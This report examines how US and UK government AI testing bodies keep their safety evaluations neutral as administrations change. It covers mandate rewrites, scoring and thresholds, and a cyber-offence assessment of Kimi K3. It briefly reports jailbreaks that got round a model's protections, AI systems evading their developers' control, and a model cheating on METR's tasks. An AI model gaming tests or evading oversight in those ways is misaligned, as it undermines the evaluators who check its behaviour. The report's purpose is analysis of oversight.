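# Keeping Government AI Safety Evaluations Neutral When Administrations Change

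## What government AI evaluators test, and where politics can enter

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, will do or will refuse to do, with a stated scoring method. The evaluator gives the model a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a grader marks the answers. The grader is sometimes a human expert, but in automated evaluations it is often another language model, which can mark large numbers of answers and apply the same rules to every model tested. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) describes automated evaluations as increasingly central to how organisations compare AI systems. The document comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies.

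AI companies evaluate their own models before release, and universities, nonprofits and contractors run evaluations too. Since 2023, governments have set up their own testing bodies.

The US centre is a small body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It has had three names since 2023 and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the mandate on NIST's CAISSI page, it tests models through voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

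The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research body in Britain's Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. According to its *About* page, it tests leading models before and after release and has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

China's regulators, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, oversee chatbots as part of policing online content. They require companies to assess and register a chatbot before offering it to the public, and the assessment covers the political content of its answers.

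One example of this work is DualChem, a test that the contractor Scale AI developed in partnership with the US centre and released in October 2026. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it consists of 600 chemistry questions selected by experts and reviewed by evaluators with doctoral-level training. The questions are "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge can serve harmless or harmful ends. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which were right about half the time. The best was right about 67% of the time. The models' assessments of which questions were dangerous often differed from the experts'. Madhu Sehwag, Scale's research lead, was most surprised that models which had flagged a question as potentially dual-use still answered it in most cases.

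DualChem touches on both capabilities and safeguards, which are worth distinguishing. A capability test measures the best a model can do when its safeguards don't interfere. A safeguard test measures whether those protections stop it from giving dangerous help. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. In November 2024, the US centre tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for skill in biology, cyberattack and software development. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) recounts that the centre also tried publicly known "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round a model's protections, and that these worked.

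### Why governments run their own tests

The simplest reason for independent testing is that companies have an interest in the results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) compares AI with cars, toys, aircraft and drugs, whose manufacturers can't be the only ones to certify that they are safe. It argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from vendors they have chosen. That overstates the lack of government testing, since the US centre had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. It is closer to the truth about what the public can see, because the centre has stopped publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

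A company's conflict of interest in testing its own model can affect which abilities it tests, as well as how it reports the results. It can leave out an ability it would rather not know about without making any of its published numbers inaccurate. The AI Security Institute counts independence "in choosing which risks to evaluate for" among the advantages of outside testers.

Governments can also run tests that companies cannot. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, states that developers frequently hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, and that the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Much of what an evaluator would need to know about nuclear weapons is secret, so a private firm would struggle to write good test questions about them or judge the answers. The US centre chairs a taskforce that brings in people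 with the necessary knowledge. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the National Security Agency and ten Energy Department laboratories among the taskforce's founding members.

Tests also become less reliable once they circulate widely, because their questions end up in the data companies use to train new models, and scores rise without a matching rise in ability. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments therefore need tests no model has seen. His argument seems right, though he has a stake in it because Scale builds such tests commercially.

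None of this gives the evaluators power over the companies. The American agreements are voluntary, and UK AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it depends on goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

### Catastrophic-risk tests and content standards

A catastrophic-risk test evaluates whether a model could help cause mass harm, for example through cyberattack, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of human control over AI systems. Sehwag gives the example of a DualChem question about how to synthesise a particular protein, where the same process can yield a useful material or a harmful one. The evaluator wants to know whether the model's instructions are correct, how much they would add to what a novice already knows (called "uplift"), and whether the model should have withheld them.

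A content standard is a rule about what a model may or must say on political, social or historical matters. To test whether a model complies, an evaluator might ask it what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Brookings noted in 2025 that the model from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused to answer questions on such topics, in keeping with China's system of content control. A Chinese examiner would pass that refusal. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists "measuring foreign political bias in models" among the US centre's projects, and the same refusal would presumably count against the model in a test of that kind.

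Two hostile governments that ask the same model the protein question should agree on whether its instructions would work, because the answer depends on chemistry. What happened in 1989 is also a question of fact. But whether a chatbot has to describe it, and in what terms, depends on a rule made by someone in authority, which a new government can change.

The two kinds of testing overlap in places. UK AISI studies how AI systems could influence people's views, and Brookings lists persuasive disinformation as a serious risk alongside weapons and cyberattack. An experiment can measure how far a chatbot shifts opinion, but deciding which shifts count as harm is much closer to setting a content standard. The US centre does both kinds of work, with foreign political bias on the same list as cyber, chemistry and biology evaluations. The research may be good, but the same director and institution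 stand behind both sorts of finding, so a reader who distrusts the political results has some reason to question the chemistry results too.

### Six points where a government can shape an evaluation

NIST has drafted a guide to automated testing, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) summarises its three stages: defining the objectives and selecting the tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. A finer division is more useful for tracing political influence, because it can include what a government does before testing starts and after the report is finished. This division has six points: choosing the subject, writing the questions, scoring, setting the threshold, staffing and funding, and publishing and using the results.

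Choosing what to test takes no technical skill and doesn't involve falsifying any results. Fenkell told FedScoop that Scale asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. That was a sensible way to proceed, but if officials had chosen another field, there would be no DualChem results.

Mandates can do the same thing less visibly. UK AISI's research areas include whether models behave as intended and whether they could copy themselves or evade control. The phrase "demonstrable risks" in the American mandate could include or exclude those subjects, depending on what a director accepts as a demonstration. Experts disagree about this even without political prompting. In March 2025, Brookings dismissed the danger of out-of-control AI destroying humanity as speculative and distracting. By September 2026, after reports of AI systems evading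 their developers' control, President Trump was asking leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact.

Two tests on the same subject can give quite different results depending on how their questions are written. According to Scale, earlier chemistry tests concentrated on openly harmful requests, while DualChem uses realistic questions whose purpose is ambiguous. A model that refuses every open request for a nerve agent would look safe on the older tests but could still answer most of the ambiguous questions. Whoever chooses the mix of open and ambiguous questions therefore has a lot of influence over the headline result. A politician would probably need expert help to exploit this, so political interference is less likely here than in the choice of subject, but it is also harder to spot.

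Scoring often requires judgment. A grader can mark a chemical procedure right or wrong, but someone has to decide how to score a partial answer, or a refusal that includes a useful hint. When a language model does the grading, those decisions are written into its instructions. NIST acknowledged in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". An administration could therefore change the methods without breaking many settled rules.

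A threshold is the score at which a result triggers a label, a warning or an action. The best models in DualChem scored about 67%, but an official can't tell from that score alone whether to worry. The same score would trigger a public warning if the threshold were 60% but not if it were 75%. Setting a threshold therefore requires a judgement about how much risk is acceptable.

Staffing and funding limit what an evaluator can attempt. The US centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, ABC News reports. In April 2026 the government hired a director for the centre, then fired that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.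 Critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

Britain also changed its reporting lines in July 2026, when the prime minister moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet, responsibility for national AI strategy and for the civil service's adoption of AI moved with it. The same department now tests AI and promotes it. Neither government's reorganisation is evidence that anyone has changed a finding.

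The last point where politics can enter is the publication and use of results. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why the US centre had suddenly stopped releasing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems. British ministers, by contrast, used a test result in April 2026, when they wrote to business leaders about Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Their letter, quoted in the law firm Wiggin's *Cyber security: government publishes open letter to businesses*, cited UK AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier model. The warning looks well founded, but ministers who can choose which findings to publicise can also withhold others.

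A government that wanted to mislead the public would probably find it easiest to stop testing a subject or withhold a report, because every figure it published would still be true. Changing the scores is riskier, since another evaluator may test the same model and get a different result. Keeping test questions secret prevents models from learning them in advance, but it weakens this check because outsiders can't repeat the test.

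### Three meanings of "neutral"

People who call for neutral evaluations can mean at least three different things, and an evaluator can satisfy one of them while failing another.

Neutrality between political parties means that a model gets the same result whichever party is in office. Brookings had a similar aim when it urged Congress to establish the US centre permanently in law and staff it with nonpartisan technical experts. The Federation of American Scientists expects partisan influence on American agencies to grow after recent Supreme Court decisions, so it would have accredited private auditors do much of the testing.

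Neutrality between countries and companies means that an evaluator holds a Chinese model to the same standard as an American one, and a favoured firm to the same standard as its rivals. The US centre's mandate has a different aim, which includes looking for backdoors and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems and working with NIST staff to secure American dominance of international standards. The centre could still measure honestly if it gave domestic models the same tests, but if it checked only foreign models for backdoors, it could not find any in American ones. Both American parties might be content with that arrangement, so an evaluator could be neutral between the parties and still favour its own country's industry.

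Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain has a better claim to the role of honest broker because UK AISI is not the product of either AI superpower. But its position is fragile. In September 2026, they note, Politico reported that the White House had asked leading American companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until US agencies had finished their reviews. UK AISI regained access after 17 days.

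The most demanding meaning of neutrality is freedom from all value judgements. This is probably unattainable, because someone has to decide what to test for, such as chemical weapons rather than spelling mistakes. DualChem's designers expected a well-behaved model to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low, which requires a judgement about what counts as a benefit. The following sections therefore deal mainly with neutrality between parties, and between countries and companies, neither of which requires an evaluator without values. Republicans and Democrats both want to prevent a nerve gas attack, so a test based on that goal can give the same result under either party.

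## How new governments rewrote the American and British mandates

An evaluator's mandate is what its government tells it to test and why. In both the United States and Britain, ministers and officials have set this mandate without legislation, so a new government can rewrite it in a press release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that the US centre's responsibilities were still not in law. The centre has changed its name twice since 2023, and its British counterpart once. Some of those changes altered what the bodies test, but others changed little besides the name.

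### The American mandate under Biden

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and any later president can cancel it. In the opening paragraph, Biden listed harms that irresponsible use of AI could worsen, including "fraud, discrimination, bias, and disinformation", lost jobs, weaker competition and risks to national security (The White House, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The order therefore treated a chatbot that is unfair to job applicants and one that helps a terrorist as parts of the same problem.

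The detailed provisions kept these subjects further apart. The order defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security, for example by making it much easier for non-experts to produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by enabling powerful cyberattacks, or by evading human control through deception. Companies training models above a certain size had to tell the government about their safety tests. Separate sections dealt with civil rights and with labelling AI-generated images and text. A later president could have deleted the civil rights section without changing the definition of a dual-use model.

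Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute two days after Biden's order, which had not named it, and around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit. The Commerce Department placed it inside NIST. In May 2024 Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, set out the institute's strategy and a plan for a global network of similar institutes (NIST, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*). That August, Anthropic and OpenAI became the first companies to agree to testing (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). By the time Biden left office, the institute had also tested a model jointly with the British and was on its second draft of guidelines for developers.

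### What Trump revoked in January 2025

Donald Trump cancelled Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He did so through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders and memoranda together, as his letter to the Speaker of the House confirms (The White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Executive Order 14179, the new administration's first order specifically on AI, came three days later.

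The reasons Trump gave for that mass revocation had little to do with AI. In the Federal Register's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions, Executive Order 14148* (2025), he accused Biden of corrupting public institutions with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), and complained about border policy and "climate extremism". The order ended the companies' duty to report tests for weapons and cyberattack risks along with the civil rights provisions, without anyone having to argue against the weapons tests in particular.

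Order 14179, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), then set the replacement policy in two pages. Its aim was to sustain America's "global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump wrote that this required the country to develop AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order uses the definition of AI in a statute but does not define ideological bias.

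It also required Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever conflicted with or obstructed the new policy. The agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions as far as the law allowed. The institute survived, perhaps partly because its existence didn't depend on the text that Trump had revoked. But its research programme dated from the Biden years, and officials could now reopen any part of it.

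### The partner agreement of March 2025

The change reached AI testing about six weeks later. NIST runs a consortium of companies, universities and nonprofits that do research alongside the institute. Each member signs a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard contract that lets outsiders work with a federal laboratory. In early March NIST sent members a new version of the agreement. *WIRED* reported the differences in an article also posted as *NIST Updates Instructions for AI Research, Removing "AI Safety" Focus*.

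NIST had dropped "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It now asked them to give priority to reducing "ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". Human flourishing and economic competitiveness are aims taken from order 14179. The phrase leaves out the order's third aim, national security, an odd omission for an institute that mainly tested for national security risks.

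The earlier agreement had encouraged members to help find and fix models that discriminate by gender, race, age or wealth. NIST removed this language, along with references to tools for authenticating content, tracing where it came from and labelling it as AI-made.

These edits replaced a fairly concrete subject with a vague one. A researcher can test for discrimination by changing only the name on a job application and checking whether the model rates it differently. People will still argue about how large a difference matters, but they can agree on what happened. Ideological bias is much harder to identify without a definition. If a model describes the scientific consensus on climate change, one official might call the answer accurate and another ideological.

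However, the March agreement covered only what outside partners were invited to contribute, not what the institute's own staff should test. Two people familiar with the centre's work told Transformer in 2026 that it was still testing frontier models (the most advanced ones), as it had since the Biden administration. Someone who read only the agreement would probably have expected a bigger change.

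### Lutnick's "demonstrable risks"

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", but the centre would make sure that their systems "remain secure to our national security standards".

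Paulo Carvao, writing at the Harvard Kennedy School the next day, found this language "somewhat contradictory," though he otherwise read the announcement as a commitment to standards with the emphasis moved from safety to secure innovation (Carvao 2025). The two sentences are compatible if Lutnick was objecting only to censorship and regulation. But that is a strange complaint to make about this institute, which tested models by voluntary agreement and had no power to censor or regulate anyone.

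The practical part of the announcement was a list of six tasks, much of which continued the institute's existing work. The centre would stay inside NIST, sign voluntary agreements with developers, write guidelines and work with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. The phrase "demonstrable risks", with its cyber, biological and chemical examples, comes from this list.

Lutnick added several tasks that concern other countries. The centre would compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign AI, and check adversaries' models for backdoors and foreign influence. It would also represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". This last task is closer to trade negotiation than to testing. Because the centre would have to argue against foreign safety rules, it would have some reason to hope its own tests don't show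 a need for them.

The six tasks omit discrimination, misinformation and the labelling of AI-made content. They also omit loss of control, one of the three dangers in Biden's definition. Lutnick did not forbid work on loss of control, since the words "such as" leave the list of risks open, and the centre kept people who know the subject. Paul Christiano, who formerly led work at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of making models do what their designers intend, was still its head of AI safety in July 2026. But if a director asked why the centre was studying loss of control, staff could no longer point to explicit wording in the mandate.

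### The Action Plan and NIST's risk framework

Order 14179 had also called for an action plan within 180 days, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan gave the centre seventeen tasks, by NIST's count, including security research, national security evaluations and analysis of global competition. One task was to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. The same week the plan was published, Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on political bias in the models that federal agencies buy.

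The plan restored a little of what Lutnick's list had left out by proposing research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and control, with the centre as a partner. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, counts this among the centre's tasks but estimates that the centre could not afford to take part on a budget of $26 million a year. Its actual budget at the time was about $15 million, including a temporary loan. IFP also notes that the plan is phrased as what agencies "should" do, so it is a recommendation without legal force.

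One of the plan's recommendations was that NIST remove references to misinformation, DEI and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide written at Congress's request to help organisations identify and reduce the risks of AI. NIST had published the framework in January 2023, nine months before Biden's order, so revoking the order had not affected it.

Two of those subjects, DEI and climate change, were already among the complaints that opened order 14148. Misinformation fits with Lutnick's remark about censorship. The list therefore looks more like the administration's general political programme applied to a NIST document than the result of a technical review of the framework. Some deletions could still be justified. A guide to managing AI risk could probably omit DEI vocabulary and still include advice to check whether hiring software treats equally qualified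 people alike. Companies would lose something useful if NIST deleted that advice too.

The framework's companion guide for generative AI, published in July 2024, covers these subjects in one list of twelve risks. The list includes information about chemical and biological weapons, harmful bias, environmental impacts and threats to "information integrity". NIST could delete the last three without changing the weapons entry, but readers might then wonder why NIST had kept that entry.

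It is unclear whether NIST has made the changes. Its topic page, NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), still listed the framework on 30 September 2026, fourteen months after the plan, with no indication of a revised edition. NIST was then also working on a supplement for critical infrastructure. By contrast, the page's title changed from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" within about a day of Trump's order to use the new term. Rewriting a technical guide that many organisations have built their procedures around takes much longer than replacing a phrase, and NIST may also have been in no hurry.

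### Two more renamings in 2026

The consortium kept "safety" in its name for almost a year after the institute lost it. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, and told The National (2026) and other outlets that the change reflected "newly expanded goals" that include innovation and adoption. Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST said they had to sign an amendment accepting the changes. By then, the international network of government testers had also dropped the word from its name.

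The new consortium has six task groups. According to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026), one covers chemical and biological security, and NIST was restarting it from the old consortium. The consortium's work on this subject had evidently lapsed for a time while the subject stayed in the centre's mandate, so a subject can remain in a mandate after the group working on it has stopped.

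Another group, "Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations", shares its name with an existing programme at IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. The programme studies how language models can mislead the analysts who use them. Bias in this sense is mostly a fault that makes a model unreliable, which may explain why the word appears despite the March 2025 edits. It is unclear from the title alone whether the group's work will include discrimination by race or gender.

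On 29 September, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the latest change of name. President Trump had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, explains that the order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. Trump had first polled his followers on social media, where 65% of more than 50,000 votes favoured "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence". SI has the same legal definition as AI, so it includes systems that nobody would consider superhuman.

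CAISI accordingly became CAISSI. Its published mandate is Lutnick's list of six tasks with "SI" in place of "AI". The other main change is that "NIST staff" replaces two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The examples of demonstrable risks are identical. The centre's work has also continued, and it is taking comments until February 2027 on draft practices for measuring uplift.

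This renaming is the best evidence that an agency's name can change without changing its mandate, but it still causes problems. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump called people who still use the old term "the enemy". A technical agency's choice of words can now look like a sign of loyalty. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", while several federal departments use both terms on the same page. The next president may well rename the centre again, which would give outsiders a fourth set of initials to search for when looking up old results.

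### Britain's change of 2025

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched Britain's institute in November 2023. Its founding document covered many of the same topics as Biden's order. The institute would test whether models could help with cybercrime, biological and chemical science or large disinformation campaigns, and whether they might deceive their operators, copy themselves or resist correction. It would also look at effects on society, including biased outputs, privacy and trust in democratic institutions.

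Labour won the general election of July 2024 and at first left this unchanged. In February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute. The encyclopedia article *Artificial intelligence safety institute* covers both this renaming and the American one that year. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. It also said a new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse.

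Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change. If he was right, bias had never been a large part of that work, and the announcement served mainly to tell outsiders what to expect. The timing suggests that some of those outsiders were in Washington. Trump had signed order 14179 three weeks earlier, and Britain had just joined the United States in declining to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. Still, ministers may have wanted a narrower institute for their own reasons, and a wish to please Washington would not make the narrower scope a bad idea.

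British ministers ruled out work on both bias and freedom of speech, so the institute would address neither the complaint, heard more often on the left, that models discriminate nor the complaint, heard more often on the right, that they censor. By contrast, NIST replaced the left's concern with the right's in the American partner agreement.

The British mandate still included loss of control and the study of how AI might influence people's views. The research on influence is what remains of the 2023 interest in disinformation. It now covers how persuasive a model is, but not which opinions are false.

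The institute has also become more closely tied to the security services. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The narrower mandate evidently hasn't stopped the institute from doing useful work. Transformer noted that the safety reports for new models from OpenAI and Anthropic listed several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI.

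Andy Burnham's government has kept the institute's name and general scope. The main change of 2026 was the institute's move to the Cabinet Office in July, which changed the department it answers to but not its list of subjects. Britain is therefore a milder test than the United States. Its institute has worked under both Conservative and Labour ministers, but the one deliberate cut to its subjects came partway through a government, not when power passed between parties.

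### Did the changes take politics out or put it in?

The Trump administration says that Biden's officials put politics into AI policy and that the new government removed it. This argument has some merit. Judging misinformation means deciding which statements are false, and governments make mistakes about that and have an interest in the answer. People also disagree about what counts as fair. A lending model can approve equal shares of two groups or apply the same cut-off to everyone, but it usually can't do both when the groups' finances differ. An agency that also tests AI models for nerve-agent risks might reasonably want to stay out of those disputes to protect trust in its other results. The British decision supports this argument, since a centre-left government made a similar cut.

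Critics reply that the administration put its own politics in. They can point out that discrimination harms users, disproportionately minorities and poorer groups, and that in areas such as hiring and lending it is often illegal whoever governs. Labelling AI-made content is also hard to call partisan, because a bank needs the same tools to detect a faked voice as a newspaper needs to detect a faked speech. And the phrase "ideological bias" conflicts with any aim of getting the government out of judging political content, because identifying such bias requires making those judgments.

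The critics have the better case on the March 2025 agreement. Deleting "AI fairness" could have been a move toward neutrality, but adding an undefined phrase from the president's own order was not. The Action Plan's list of words to delete has the same problem. The administration's account fits the June 2025 mandate better, at least for domestic politics. Either party could defend the mandate's core focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks, and none of the six tasks requires the centre to judge the politics of American models. The rivalry Lutnick added to the mandate was between countries rather than parties.

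### Which subjects survived

The table shows whether each subject appeared in the main public statements of what the two bodies and their partners should work on. Staff may still have worked on subjects marked "no".

| Subject | US, 2023–24 | US, March–July 2025 | US, late 2026 | Britain, 2023 | Britain, since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
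| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Not in the centre's six tasks; Action Plan proposes research on control | Not in the six tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | Yes, as discrimination | Discrimination out, "ideological bias" in | A consortium group on "bias effects" | Yes | No |
| Misinformation | Yes, with labelling of AI-made content | No | No | Yes | Only as research on persuasion |
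| Foreign propaganda | Not a separate subject | Yes, in adversaries' models | Yes, in adversaries' models | Not a separate subject | Not a separate subject |

Cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons are the only subjects with a "yes" in every column. The simplest explanation is that neither party gains by dropping tests for attacks that both want to prevent. These subjects also have powerful supporters in the defence and intelligence agencies, whichever party is in office. Some of Biden's agenda has come back under Trump. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that certain tasks in Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, resemble those in the Biden order Trump revoked.

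The table shows that the American centre's list of tasks dropped loss of control, a catastrophic risk, and added foreign propaganda, a matter of political content. The changes therefore weren't simply a matter of keeping catastrophic risks and removing content standards. In the United States, a subject seems to have been kept or added if officials could describe it as a threat from an enemy, whether a terrorist, a hacker or a foreign state. Loss of control involves no such enemy, because the danger comes from the product itself, which is often made by an American company.

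The severity of a risk may not be enough to keep tests for it in the mandate when governments change. Agreement between the parties has so far kept weapons and cyber tests in the American mandate without any law requiring them. It did not keep work on loss of control, even though the British institute tests for that under the heading of security. The American centre has been through only one change of party, from Democratic to Republican, so nobody yet knows what a Democratic president would do with a mandate that Trump's officials wrote. Restoring everything in Biden's order would bring back the work on loss of control, but also the work on bias and misinformation, which the next Republican president would have reason to delete.

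## How a catastrophic-risk test is built, and where judgement enters

Weapons and cyber tests have stayed in the American and British mandates through every rewrite, but that doesn't determine their results. Evaluators have some room for judgement at each step of a cyber test: describing a threat, choosing tasks that represent it, getting the model to perform at its best, scoring the results, combining the scores, setting a threshold and reaching a verdict.

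A test from July 2026 illustrates most of these steps. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the model's weights by 27 July. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model privately and alter it. UK AISI and the US centre, then called CAISI, tested Kimi K3 together and published a preliminary assessment of its cyberattack skills on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI (2026)).

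### From a threat to a set of tasks

A threat scenario describes who might attack whom, and what a model would contribute. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes test design as a chain from the safety concerns of whoever commissions the test to the specific questions it must answer. The tasks the two institutes chose for Kimi K3 suggest a scenario in which an attacker has a model attack a company's computers on its own.

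One set of tasks was ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a description and the patch that fixed it, and tries to build a working attack. The other set was "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. The institutes estimate that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

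Both tests are easier than a real attack in some ways. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw, so it doesn't test whether the model could find one. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately left a way through. The institutes therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once someone has given it a way in.

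Testing on a different network could have changed the headline result. The AI Security Institute has a harder network called "Cooling Tower", which a version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 on The Last Ones. If the institutes had used only Cooling Tower, Kimi K3 would probably have failed every attempt and looked much less worrying.

### Getting the model's best performance

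A casual test will understate what a model can do. Evaluators call the work of drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation". They might rewrite the prompts, give the model software tools, or have several copies of it criticise one another's work. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the computing power for training would. It calls elicitation "part science, part craft", so two honest teams could get different results from the same model.

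How hard the evaluators should try depends on the attacker they have in mind. A foreign intelligence service could spend months on elicitation, while a teenager would probably just type in a request.

Results also depend on the computing budget, which evaluators usually measure in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes. In UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers raised the limit on cyber tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, and the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours of a skilled person's work to 14. No model the institute tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

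Kimi K3 had 100 million. With a limit of 20 million, the institutes would probably have recorded no completed attacks by any model, and their report would still have been accurate. An evaluator could set the limit too low because it was short of money, without any political pressure, or deliberately, to get reassuring results. Outsiders would notice only if the report stated the limit.

### Scoring

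Many cyber tests record only success or failure. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) object that this hides how far a model got, and that some tests count crashing a program as success even though taking control of it is much harder. They divide an attack into 16 milestones, from running the faulty code to taking full control. A program checks each milestone, so the result doesn't rely on another language model's opinion.

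The US centre reports the percentage of milestones a model reaches. This measure weights all milestones equally, although full control is worth far more to an attacker than a crash. The table shows how much the choice of measure affects the comparison. The American ExploitBench average comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and the other figures come from the joint assessment.

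| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading US models | Kimi K3 as a share of the US result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average progress through The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 | 60% |
| ExploitBench milestones reached | 32% | 76% | 42% |
| Attempts that completed The Last Ones | 1 in 10 | 7 in 10 for the best model | 14% |
| ExploitBench flaws turned into full control | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 | 0% |

Kimi K3 is well behind the American level on all four measures. But a press officer could cite the same report to describe it as either more than halfway to that level or incapable of the most serious kind of attack.

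Models that cheat create another scoring problem. When the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it estimated that the model had a 50% chance of completing tasks about 11 hours long if cheating counted as failure, and tasks more than 270 hours long if cheating counted as success.

A model's score can also differ slightly from one report to the next. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gave that model, from another Chinese company, 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points. The Kimi K3 assessment, published the same month, put GLM-5.2 at 24%, probably because of small differences in set-up. The change is small next to the American average of 76%, but it is well outside the stated margin, which evidently doesn't cover every source of error.

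### What one success in ten attempts means

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. The obvious estimate of its success rate is 10%, but ten attempts are too few to pin the rate down. The usual textbook formula for a 95% confidence interval gives a range from minus 9% to 29%, which can't be right, because a success rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, is

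(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of attempts and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p̂ = 0.1 and n = 10, the interval runs from about 2% to 40%.

Models at these two ends would perform very differently. If the true rate were 2%, an attacker making 20 independent attempts would have about a one in three chance of at least one success. At 40%, at least one success would be almost certain. Luck could also have changed the headline result. A model with a true rate of 10% would fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time, leaving the institutes with no completed attack to report.

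More attempts would narrow the interval. With ten successes in 100, it would run from about 6% to 17%. This need not be expensive, since UK AISI estimates that one full-length run on this network costs roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, so a hundred would cost about $8,500. But the institutes had only a week before publishing, and the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited which tests they could run.

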